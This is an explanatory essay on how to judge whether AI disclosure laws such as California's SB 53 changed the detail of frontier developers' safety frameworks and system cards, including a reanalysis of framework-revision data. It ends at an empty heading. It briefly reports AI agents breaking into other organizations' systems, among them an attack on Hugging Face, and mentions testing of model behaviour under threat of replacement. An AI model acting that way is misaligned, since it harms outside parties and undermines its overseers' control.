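# How to tell whether disclosure laws caused changes in the detail of AI safety documents

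## The documents, the laws and the problem of cause

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish two kinds of safety document. A safety framework is a standing policy that explains how a developer will test its models for catastrophic risks and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is published with a particular model and reports its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Developers began writing both voluntarily. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since made parts of this practice mandatory, and over the same few years the amount of checkable information in the documents has changed. The timing alone doesn't show whether the laws caused those changes, because much else in the industry changed too.

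OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and rewritten in April 2025, is a fairly typical safety framework. The 2025 version covers three areas of danger (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves) and sets two capability levels, High and Critical. For example, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to release such a model without adequate safeguards.

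One example of a system card is the one Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, which is more than a hundred pages long. In one test, Anthropic asked people to draft plans for acquiring biological weapons, some using only the internet and others also using a model. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet-only group.

### What counts as detail

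From here on, "detail" means the share of facts on a fixed list that a document states. The list covers checkable facts about thresholds, sample sizes, test conditions and results. For the weapons-planning trial, it would include how many people took part, how long they had, how the graders scored the plans, and what score would have changed Anthropic's decision. If the list has forty facts and a card states twenty-four of them, the card's detail is 0.6.

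Page count is easier to collect but is a much worse measure of detail. The Claude Opus 4 card has long passages on the model's possible welfare and on its behaviour when it faces replacement. These are interesting but don't help a reader check the biology results, and a card could double in length this way without becoming more detailed. Page count can also understate detail, since a small table of sample sizes can settle ten entries in a quarter of a page. And a disclosure law can itself lengthen documents. California now requires developers to publish their web address and the languages a model supports, which adds words but no information about how dangerous the model is.

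### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the first US state law to specifically target frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of their time, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes disclosure, reporting and transparency obligations that have been in effect since 1 January 2026. No provision forbids releasing a model simply because it is dangerous. The state relies on developers to publish their practices, follow them and describe them truthfully.

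The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer". Nearly all the duties relevant to how detailed the safety documents are fall on this group.

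A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, the measures it takes when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks from using its models internally. "Approaches" is a loose word, and the text does not specify how many thresholds a developer needs or require them to be measurable. On a plain reading, a developer could cover all ten topics in a few pages of generalities.

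The subject is also narrow. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Bias, privacy and the emotional effects of chatbots fall outside this definition, though a system card may discuss them alongside weapons.

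A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The dated, written reason for each material change helps anyone studying causes, although the developer chooses which reason to give.

Every frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" before or when it deploys a model. The report must include seven basic items, among them the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information satisfies the duty, so developers that already published system cards did not need a new kind of document. The California Legislature did not specify how long or exact a "summary" must be. It encouraged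 developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice but did not require them to.

Some of the information goes only to the state of California. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. An earlier draft would have made such assessments public, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but legislators removed that requirement. The law may therefore have produced detail that outsiders cannot see and that a measure based on published documents will miss.

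Under the accuracy duty, a frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also must not make such a statement about its compliance with its own framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

Developers may also redact material to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. But a developer that never includes a sample size in its summary has not redacted it, so it need not explain the omission.

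Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the penalties, which depend on severity and reach at most $1 million per violation. They apply to large developers that fail to publish a compliant document, violate the accuracy duty, fail to report a serious incident, or fail to comply with their own framework. The bill once set the maximum at $10 million. The same California State Assembly analysis lists the cut to $1 million alongside the addition of the good-faith exemption, so late amendments reduced the liability for a wrong statement in two ways.

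### The European Union, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act works mainly through a regulator. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model and send them to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

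The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of the wording of California's law, including the accuracy duty and the grounds for redaction. But it adds the words "in detail" to the requirement that a framework describe how the developer handles each topic, and it allows penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

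Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028, and must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The penalties match New York's.

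### Why the law could push either way

The publication duty in SB 53 should increase disclosure by raising the minimum that developers must publish. A developer that used to release models without describing its risk tests now has to describe them, and a developer with no framework has to write one.

A disclosure law should have the largest effect on developers whose documents were least detailed beforehand. The California Legislature found that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, but complained that not all of them reported enough. The legal minimum changes very little for a company whose cards already covered far more than the law requires.

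The other duties push companies toward less detail, especially those that had been most precise. Suppose one developer's framework promises a trial with at least 50 participants before every major release, while a rival's promises appropriate human studies. Six months later both are in a hurry, and each tests 20 people. The first developer has failed to comply with its own framework, which is itself a violation, while the rival has arguably done what it promised. A lawyer who read both texts beforehand would advise the first developer to remove the number.

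The cost of a promise, roughly, is the chance of breaking it, times the chance that the Attorney General finds out and sues, times the penalty plus whatever the lawsuit and the headlines cost. Vague wording drives the first two factors towards zero. Illinois's audits should strengthen the incentive, since an auditor raises the chance that somebody notices a missed commitment. (An auditor might also insist on commitments definite enough to audit. It is hard to know in advance which tendency would win.)

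The statute's good-faith exemption covers false or misleading statements, but not a failure to follow one's framework. On the face of the text, it therefore excuses an honest mistake in reporting a test result and not an honest failure to run a promised test. If legal caution removes detail, commitments in frameworks should lose more detail than results in system cards.

The legal pressure may be stronger than the maximum fine suggests. That fine is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can owe it, but the text has no rule for counting violations, and a company may fear a public lawsuit by the Attorney General far more than the fine. Vague writing is also risky, because the accuracy duty bans "misleading" statements as well as false ones, and a soft phrase that hides a bad result could count as misleading. In New York, the words "in detail" will give the Attorney General an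 argument against a framework made of generalities.

The direction of a change in detail after a disclosure law takes effect is not enough to establish whether the law caused it. Detail may rise because the law worked or fall because it backfired. The law could also have both effects and leave the average unchanged, if developers that had disclosed little add enough to meet the minimum while those that had disclosed the most cut back.

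### Counterfactual, confounder and channel

For example, a town might install a speed camera on its main street and see crashes there fall from 30 to 20 over the following year. To know whether the camera prevented ten crashes, we would need to know how many the street would have had that year without it. Nobody can observe this number, called the counterfactual, because the town did install the camera. Every method for finding causes is in the end a way of estimating the counterfactual.

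Now suppose the council also resurfaced the street in March. Better grip would have reduced crashes even without the camera, say to 24, so the camera accounts for only four of the ten. The new surface is a confounder, a separate cause that arrived at the same time and whose effect can be mistaken for the camera's.

Suppose, finally, that some drivers switched to the bypass to avoid the camera, and the lighter traffic on the main street led to fewer crashes. That reduction is part of the camera's effect. The lighter traffic is a channel, a step through which the cause works. An analyst who corrects for it will remove part of the real effect. This mistake is as bad as forgetting the new surface, and easier to make because the correction seems careful.

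The effect of disclosure laws on a safety document can be written as D₁ − D₀, where D₁ is the detail of the published document and D₀ is the detail it would have had, on the same date and for the same model, if no disclosure law had been in force or forthcoming. D₁ can be measured with patience, but D₀ has to be inferred. Last year's document is only a first guess at D₀, because at least five other things were also changing the level of detail: competition and faster releases, the withholding of details that could help an attacker, growing model capability, changing evaluation methods, and staff changes.

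These causes can be confounders or channels, depending on whether the law brought them about. If a developer's best evaluators leave for a rival that pays more, and the next card is less detailed, the departures are a confounder. If the developer hires compliance lawyers because of SB 53 and the lawyers cut the sample sizes from the draft, the hiring is a channel, and the lost detail counts as the law's effect. In both cases, outsiders see a change of staff followed by a vaguer document.

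## Choosing the law, the date and the predicted change

The claim "the law reduced detail" becomes testable once whoever makes it has named, before counting anything, the legal duty involved, the date from which that duty could have had an effect, the facts that should change, and the direction of the change. Without those choices, almost any pattern in the documents can be made to fit the claim. Suppose a developer's system cards become more precise in 2025 and its framework becomes looser in 2026. One person could cite the framework as proof of the claim, while another cites the cards to refute it. A third could get a different answer by substituting the European Union's law for California's and moving the start date back five months.

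### Three testable versions

Even "SB 53 reduced detail" is too coarse, because some of the law's duties encourage more detail and others encourage less. The statement combines at least three claims.

The minimum claim is that, from 1 January 2026, the publication duty should lead developers that used to disclose the least to state more facts about their catastrophic-risk assessments in their system cards than they otherwise would have. The prediction does not apply to developers that already exceeded the required minimum.

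The commitment claim is about the penalty for failing to comply with one's own framework. If developers fear this penalty, their frameworks should contain fewer definite promises than before, such as numbers of participants, deadlines and named tests. The start date has to be earlier than 1 January 2026, because a cautious lawyer would want the looser wording in place by that day.

If the accuracy duty affects how cards report results, cards published from 2026 on should give fewer exact results about catastrophic risk. This drop should be smaller than the loss of promises from frameworks because of the good-faith exemption.

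"Up" and "down" here mean compared with what would have happened without the law. In a letter supporting SB 53, reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), Anthropic warned that without the bill, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Suppose Anthropic was right, and competition alone would have cut a card's detail from 0.60 to 0.45. If the card comes out at 0.50, detail fell by 0.10 even though the law raised it by 0.05.

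### A calendar of legal and rival events

A start date is only useful if the analyst knows what else happened around it, so the table below lists legal events beside other events that could have changed the documents. The SB 53 dates come from the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The California Governor's Office announced the signing the same day in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

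| Date | Legal event | Rival event |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | | Developers make voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | |
| 29 September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | |
| 7 January 2025 | Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 53 | |
| February 2025 | | Seoul deadline for publishing frameworks |
| May 2025 | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 |
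| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | |
| 1 July 2025 | US Senate votes 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws | |
| 8 July 2025 | Amendments add publication duties to SB 53 | |
| 10 July 2025 | EU publishes its Code of Practice | |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | |
| 7 August 2025 | | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 5 September 2025 | Last amendments to SB 53 | |
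| 13 September 2025 | Legislature gives SB 53 final approval | |
| 29 September 2025 | Governor signs SB 53 | |
| November 2025 | | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro; Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| December 2025 | Presidential order against state AI laws; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect; deadline under AB 2013, the training-data law | |
| 5 February 2026 | | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex |
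| March 2026 | New York's governor signs the amended RAISE Act | |
| 9 June 2026 | | Anthropic publishes the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | AI agents from two developers break into other organizations' systems |
| 2 August 2026 | European Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models | |
| 3 September 2026 | | OpenAI begins rolling out GPT-6 Astra |
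| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act takes effect | |
| 2 August 2027 | EU deadline for models released before August 2025 | |
| January 2028 | Illinois's yearly audits begin | |

The 2026 release dates come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), and from Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

Several of these events happened within days of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5, with a new system card, five days later. California's SB 53 gained its publication duties two days before the EU published the Code of Practice, so timing alone can't show that California caused a change in documents that summer.

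The worst overlap is in the summer of 2026. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. It described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The Commission's enforcement powers began three days later. If an August card has much more detail than a June card about how a developer contains its agents, the developer may have been responding to the Commission's new powers, the July incidents, or both.

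Federal policy also complicates the timeline because it changed the chance that state laws would survive. The Senate's 99–1 vote removed one threat to them a week before SB 53 became a disclosure bill. In December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A developer reading that order could reasonably have judged a vague or late document less risky than before, although the text of SB 53 hadn't changed.

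### When SB 53 became a disclosure law

January 2025, when Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, is a bad starting point because the bill did not yet contain the duties that matter here. Until July it dealt with whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. On 9 July, Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding a requirement for the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations. He drew on a report that the governor's working group on frontier AI had released on 17 June.

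Using January 2025, when SB 53 was introduced, as the start date would attribute to the bill a change it did not cause. Developers at the Seoul summit had promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025, and several companies published their first frameworks that month. A chart would therefore show a jump just after the bill was introduced.

Even an official document can suggest the wrong date. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, a Senate floor analysis, attributes the publication duties to the Assembly's amendments of 5 September. The Senate had last voted on the bill in May, so its analysts probably grouped all the Assembly's changes since then under the date of the latest text. Developers who were following the bill had known about publication duties for two months by 5 September.

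### The penalty fell before the law passed

SB 53 became a disclosure bill in July 2025 and took effect in January 2026. In between, legal pressure fell in one important respect, because the maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million. The cut came between mid-July, when the Assembly's privacy committee first approved the bill, and 11 September, when the bill came back to the committee.

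Some invented odds show how much this could matter. Suppose a developer's lawyers thought in July that the bill had a 50% chance of becoming law. With a $10 million fine, the developer's exposure was $5 million. By mid-September, with both houses behind the bill, the lawyers might have put the chance at 80%. But the fine was now $1 million, so the exposure was $0.8 million, a drop of more than four-fifths. If fear of the fine was making documents vaguer, we'd expect the strongest effect in the summer of 2025 and some recovery afterwards.

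Comparing the maximum penalties exaggerates the drop, though. Penalties in the July version rose in tiers with the seriousness of the violation, and the $10 million figure was for the worst cases. Trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that under the September version a paperwork error could cost $1 million. For a minor violation, the penalty may have changed little or even risen.

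The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists other changes from the same weeks that also matter for choosing the date. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. A company with revenue of $200 million therefore had reason to prepare for the full set of duties in July but not in September, so it is not a clean example of either a covered or an uncovered developer.

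The amendments also changed how much detail the law required. In their letter complaining about paperwork errors, the trade groups said they appreciated the changes to "the level of detail required of the AI Safety Framework". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. So developers influenced the law as well as being influenced by it. Wiener's office described the July text as writing developers' existing voluntary commitments into law. If a 2026 framework closely matches the statute, the reason may be that legislators copied the industry's frameworks.

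New York also cut back its bill. In September 2025, the RAISE Act had passed both houses but the governor had not yet signed it, and it carried penalties of up to $30 million for a repeat violation. The final version allows up to $3 million. A study that codes each law as "off" and then "on" will miss both cuts.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, also complicates the baseline. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53. It would have required third-party audits and made redacted safety records public, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or 30% for a repeat offense. Developers who published cards in the summer of 2024 did so before the veto, when the bill could still become law, so documents from those months don't show what developers disclosed without legal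 pressure.

### Two laws on one day

The effective date of SB 53, 1 January 2026, is a problem because it was also the deadline for developers to comply with AB 2013, an earlier California law about training data. According to the legislative digest of SB 53 on CalMatters, a California news site, AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to post documentation about the data they used for training, and to do so again for each new system and each substantial modification.

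Suppose an analyst uses a broad transparency score with forty entries, four of them about training data. A developer that previously stated none of those four and now states them all gains 0.10. If the same developer drops four test results from its next card for fear of the accuracy duty, the two changes cancel out, and the analyst concludes that the laws had no effect. The narrower list behind "detail" avoids most of this problem.

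AB 2013 has no computing threshold, so it reaches many small developers that SB 53 doesn't. These developers are an imperfect comparison group for SB 53 because they had to comply with AB 2013 by the day SB 53 took effect, and they may have improved other documents at the same time. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) reports that California enacted more than a dozen AI laws that autumn, so a change in a 2026 document isn't necessarily a response to SB 53.

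### Anticipation

Anticipation is a change that somebody makes before a law takes effect because they expect the law. Companies have reason to act early because building a reporting process takes months, and a developer that launches a model in January has to run its tests in the autumn. The best evidence on how much anticipation matters comes from European rules on sustainability reporting, which have companies describe their effects on the environment and society.

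The European Union passed its first CSR (corporate social responsibility) reporting directive in 2014 and required large listed firms to report from the 2017 fiscal year. Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, studied whether covered firms changed their CSR activities as well as their reports. Covered firms increased these activities, starting before the directive took force, and the increase was concentrated in firms that had previously done little and reported little. The researchers also checked other outcomes, such as new initiatives, to see whether firms were merely polishing their image, and ran tests to separate the directive's effect from general European trends. They concluded that the increases were real.

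The lesson for safety documents is mainly about timing. The directive passed three years before the first year it covered, and a study that treated 2016 as "before" would have used a baseline the directive had already changed. But the outcome was activity, not the detail of a report, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to safety documents.

*Are firms (getting) ready for the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive* (Kosi and Relard, 2023) follows 99 German firms from 2020 to 2022 and examines their reports directly. The EU announced this directive, which is stricter than the earlier one, in April 2021 and passed it in December 2022, with the first reports due in 2025. The earlier directive already covered 49 of the firms. The other 50 had no reporting duty yet but would come under the new directive.

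Each report could score up to four points: one for existing, one for "double materiality" (covering both the firm's effect on the world and the world's effect on the firm), one for an outside check, and one for putting the information in the management report. Among the 49 experienced firms, the number using double materiality rose from 14 in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 26 in 2022, and the number with an outside check rose from 22 to 25 to 31. The average score works out at about 1.9 in 2020 and 2.4 in 2022. In a regression that controlled for size, profitability and industry, the odds of a higher score were about 2.4 times as high after the announcement as before (p = 0.013).

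Voluntary reporting hardly changed among the 50 newcomers. Four published a report in 2020, four in 2021 and five in 2022. Kosi and Relard suspect that these smaller firms lacked the resources to prepare, but they didn't study the reasons and warn that the result is fragile because there were so few reports.

The rise among the experienced firms is weaker evidence of anticipation than the p-value suggests. Kosi and Relard had only one baseline year, 2020, so their data can't show whether scores were already rising. They also had no comparison group of similar firms that the new directive would not cover, and they note that interest in voluntary outside checks was growing anyway. The double-materiality point depended on a keyword search, and a firm can adopt a fashionable phrase without telling readers much more. Their result fits both anticipation and a trend that would have continued without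 the directive.

In the first study, laggards made most of the early changes, while in the second, experienced firms did. These results may not conflict, because the studies measured different things under different directives, but neither is a safe guide to which AI developers will move early. A company with more than $500 million in revenue is unlikely to wait for lack of money, although it could still lack people who know how to write a framework. In both studies, the early movers did more than before. Neither study tested whether companies become vaguer ahead of a law, as the commitment claim requires.

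### What anticipation does to an estimate

Take a developer that publishes eight system cards, and suppose for simplicity that the law is the only thing affecting their detail. The two cards from 2024 and the two from spring 2025 each have detail of 0.60. Lawyers start cutting after SB 53 gains its publication duties, so the two cards from autumn 2025 come out at 0.54. The two from 2026 come out at 0.50. The law's full effect is −0.10. What an analyst finds depends on the dates:

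| Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| All cards before and after 7 January 2025 (introduction) | −0.05 |
| All cards before and after 8 July 2025 (publication duties added) | −0.08 |
| All cards before and after 1 January 2026 (effective date) | −0.08 |
| 2026 cards against autumn 2025 cards only | −0.04 |
| 2026 cards against cards from before 8 July 2025 | −0.10 |

When the start date is too early, untouched cards dilute the "after" group. With the effective date, cards that the law has already changed contaminate the "before" group. In that second case the bias has a simple form. If τ is the law's full effect, a is the part that had already happened before the effective date, and s is the share of "before" documents that it had reached, the estimate is

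τ − s × a

For all the cards before and after 1 January 2026, τ is −0.10, a is −0.06, and s is one third, since two of the six earlier cards were affected. The estimate is therefore −0.10 + 0.02 = −0.08. If every earlier card in the comparison had already adjusted fully, the estimate would be zero even if the law had a large effect.

Anticipation can also exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign. If developers add detail while a bill is pending, to persuade legislators that voluntary disclosure works, the last cards before the effective date might score 0.65. If scores then settle at 0.50 once the law is in force, comparing only those neighboring cards gives −0.15, which is 50% larger than the true effect of −0.10. Alternatively, nervous lawyers might cut too much in the autumn, lowering scores to 0.48, and then allow a little more detail when no lawsuit comes. If scores again settle at 0.50,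 the same comparison gives +0.02, and the law appears to have increased detail.

The estimate in the last row of the table is correct because it leaves out the months in which anticipation was likely. For SB 53, these run from 8 July to 31 December 2025. Leaving them out creates a gap of nearly six months, in which OpenAI released GPT-5, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. A longer gap gives other causes more time to affect the documents, so it makes sense to report the estimate with and without the gap and see how far the two differ.

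The baseline also needs a start date. Between the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 and the July 2025 amendments to SB 53, California had no pending bill for about nine months that would have made developers publish frameworks or risk assessments. This period is the cleanest baseline available for California, though the EU had already enacted its law and New York passed the RAISE Act near the end of the period. A baseline unaffected by any of these laws would have to come from before they were in prospect, when there were few system cards and hardly any frameworks to compare.

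Frameworks need different dates from system cards because a developer publishes a card when it releases a model but can rewrite its framework at any time. SB 53 gave developers a reason to rewrite theirs before 2026. Its duty to justify material changes began only on 1 January 2026, so a developer that deleted a promise in December 2025 did not have to explain the deletion under SB 53, or comply with the deleted promise once the law took effect. If the commitment claim is right, deletions should therefore be concentrated in the last three months of 2025, after the governor signed the bill. An analyst who counts only revisions from 2026 would miss them.

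## What a before-and-after comparison can and cannot show

The simplest way to estimate a disclosure law's effect is to measure the detail of documents from before and after the law and take the difference. This uses the earlier documents' detail as an estimate of D₀, the detail the later documents would have had without the law. That only works if the same developers appear in both periods, the method of measurement stays the same, and nothing else that matters happened in between. The calendar of rival events shows that many other relevant things did happen. Even without them, a change in which developers are measured, or how, can produce a large apparent effect.

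### A census of framework revisions

The best data so far come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how developers change their safety frameworks and how much of the change they tell readers about. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions, for a total of 19 revisions, and Zhu traced 12 of these commitment by commitment.

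A commitment here is a sentence in which a developer undertakes to do something, however strongly worded, from "must" to "may". Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Commitments with no counterpart in the old version count as additions. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold, who acts, how strongly the developer is bound, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020–2024, and the next version dropped the number and the years.

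Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would learn which commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if they would learn which kind of commitment had changed but not how. DeepMind wrote in its post that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, so the loss of the 2x figure counts as partially announced. All other changes are silent. The strict "silent revision rate" counts both silent and partially announced changes, and the lenient rate counts only silent ones.

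Developers published an account of the changes for eight of the twelve traced revisions. The other four are xAI's, which published none. Of the 392 material changes in those eight revisions, 252 (64%) were unannounced on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. Zhu also found that, across all twelve revisions, developers loosened 230 of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially (75%), by weakening them, removing them or moving them out.

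Neither number measures detail. The silent revision rate describes the changelog rather than the framework, and the weakening share includes changes that make a commitment less binding without removing any facts, such as replacing "will" with "may". The study's closest evidence on detail is Zhu's observation that commitments about thresholds repeatedly lost their numbers. DeepMind's 2x is one example. In another, from June 2026, xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often a model may give dishonest answers on a benchmark with a general statement about acceptable risk. Zhu gives no count of such losses.

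### Who did the coding

No human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who calls this the study's most consequential limitation. A Claude model first coded all 710 rows of the coding sheet. Zhu, who had written the codebook and had a hypothesis to test, then reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. The later reliability checks also used Claude models.

Two further Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments and agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed less with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu rechecked the disputed rows, the strict rate fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.64, but the lenient rate fell from 0.53 to 0.30.

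One of the main results depends on the boundary the coders disagreed about. On the strict reading, developers left 70% of weakenings unannounced but only 52% of strengthenings, so they appear to avoid announcing bad news. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33% and 30%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Coding errors matter less in a before-and-after comparison if they are the same in both periods, but here they may differ. Anthropic's framework supplies 165 of the 392 changes, and Anthropic's models did most of the coding. Because the mix of companies changed between periods, any bias towards or against particular companies would affect the comparison.

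### The split at 1 January 2026

Zhu divides the eight revisions at the date SB 53 took effect, but reports the split only briefly and disclaims any causal conclusion from so few revisions. The comparison is still worth working through because people will make others like it.

| Date of new version | Revision | Material changes | Unannounced (strict) | Existing commitments weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
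| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 44 (0.56) | 47 of 57 |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 24 (0.57) | 30 of 32 |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 24 (0.75) | 17 of 23 |
| **Before 2026** | | **153** | **92 (0.60)** | |
| February 2026 | Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 18 (0.86) | 9 of 13 |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 58 (0.67) | 56 of 60 |
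| 7 April 2026 | Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 54 (0.67) | 11 of 24 |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 13 (0.48) | 6 of 16 |
| 7 July 2026 | Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 17 (0.71) | 11 of 15 |
| **From 2026** | | **239** | **160 (0.67)** | |

The unannounced share rose by about 7 points. A standard test for the difference between two proportions gives p ≈ 0.17. If the date made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. That is weak evidence, and the p-value overstates its strength because the test treats the 392 changes as independent.

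The data are closer to eight observations than to 392, because changes within one revision are not independent. The same people write the account of the whole revision at one sitting, and a single passage can decide the status of many changes. In February 2026 Anthropic explained in a post that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu counts that passage as announcing the end of two promises, one to pause training and one to delete model weights. If Anthropic had cut the passage, both changes would have been unannounced.

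A permutation test takes this into account. If the date made no difference, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and any three of the eight revisions could just as well have been the early ones. There are 56 ways to choose three from eight. Computing the gap for each of them from Zhu's counts shows that 21 of the 56 give a gap of 7 points or more in one direction or the other. So p = 21/56, or about 0.38, and a gap like the real one is quite ordinary. (Even this is a little generous, since Anthropic and DeepMind each appear twice and their two revisions are probably related.)

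DeepMind published its first revision in the table on 22 September 2025, a week before the governor signed SB 53 and more than two months after the bill gained its publication duties. If developers were already anticipating the law, this revision doesn't belong in the "before" group. Without it, the earlier rate drops to 0.56 and the gap widens to 11 points. The naive test, which is the wrong one here, then gives p ≈ 0.046, just passing the conventional threshold for significance. The permutation test on the remaining seven revisions gives p = 5/21, or about 0.24.

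### Different companies on each side

Only Anthropic and DeepMind appear in both periods. Anthropic's unannounced share rose from 0.56 to 0.67, while DeepMind's fell from 0.75 to 0.48. Their combined share rose only from 0.61 to 0.63. Most of the 7-point gap therefore comes from OpenAI leaving the sample and Microsoft, Meta and Naver entering it.

Anthropic also switched from an itemised changelog to an explanatory post, while DeepMind did the reverse. Each left a smaller share of its changes unannounced when it published an itemised list. Across all eight revisions, Zhu couldn't distinguish the effect of format from chance, but the change of format explains these two companies' results at least as well as the change in the law does.

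Naver, a South Korean internet company, has probably not trained a model large enough to fall under SB 53. If so, its revision can't show the law's effect and belongs in a comparison group. Removing it barely changes the later rate (143 of 215, still 0.67), but nobody could have known that beforehand. Zhu also had only an English summary page for Naver's earlier version, so the new version appears to add more than it did.

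The split also leaves out some of the most transparent revisions. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic published four more versions of its framework, each with a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu traced one of them and found five material changes, all visible in the markup. Such revisions score zero by definition, and Zhu excludes them from the calculation. The comparison therefore counts only Anthropic's largest 2026 revision, which the company disclosed poorly, and omits the smaller ones it disclosed completely.

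SB 53 also gave developers little reason to lower this rate, because a developer can justify a revision, as the law requires, without listing what it changed. Zhu makes this point to argue for a duty to list every change. It also means that a flat or rising rate after January 2026 doesn't show that developers ignored the law.

### Fewer weakenings after the law

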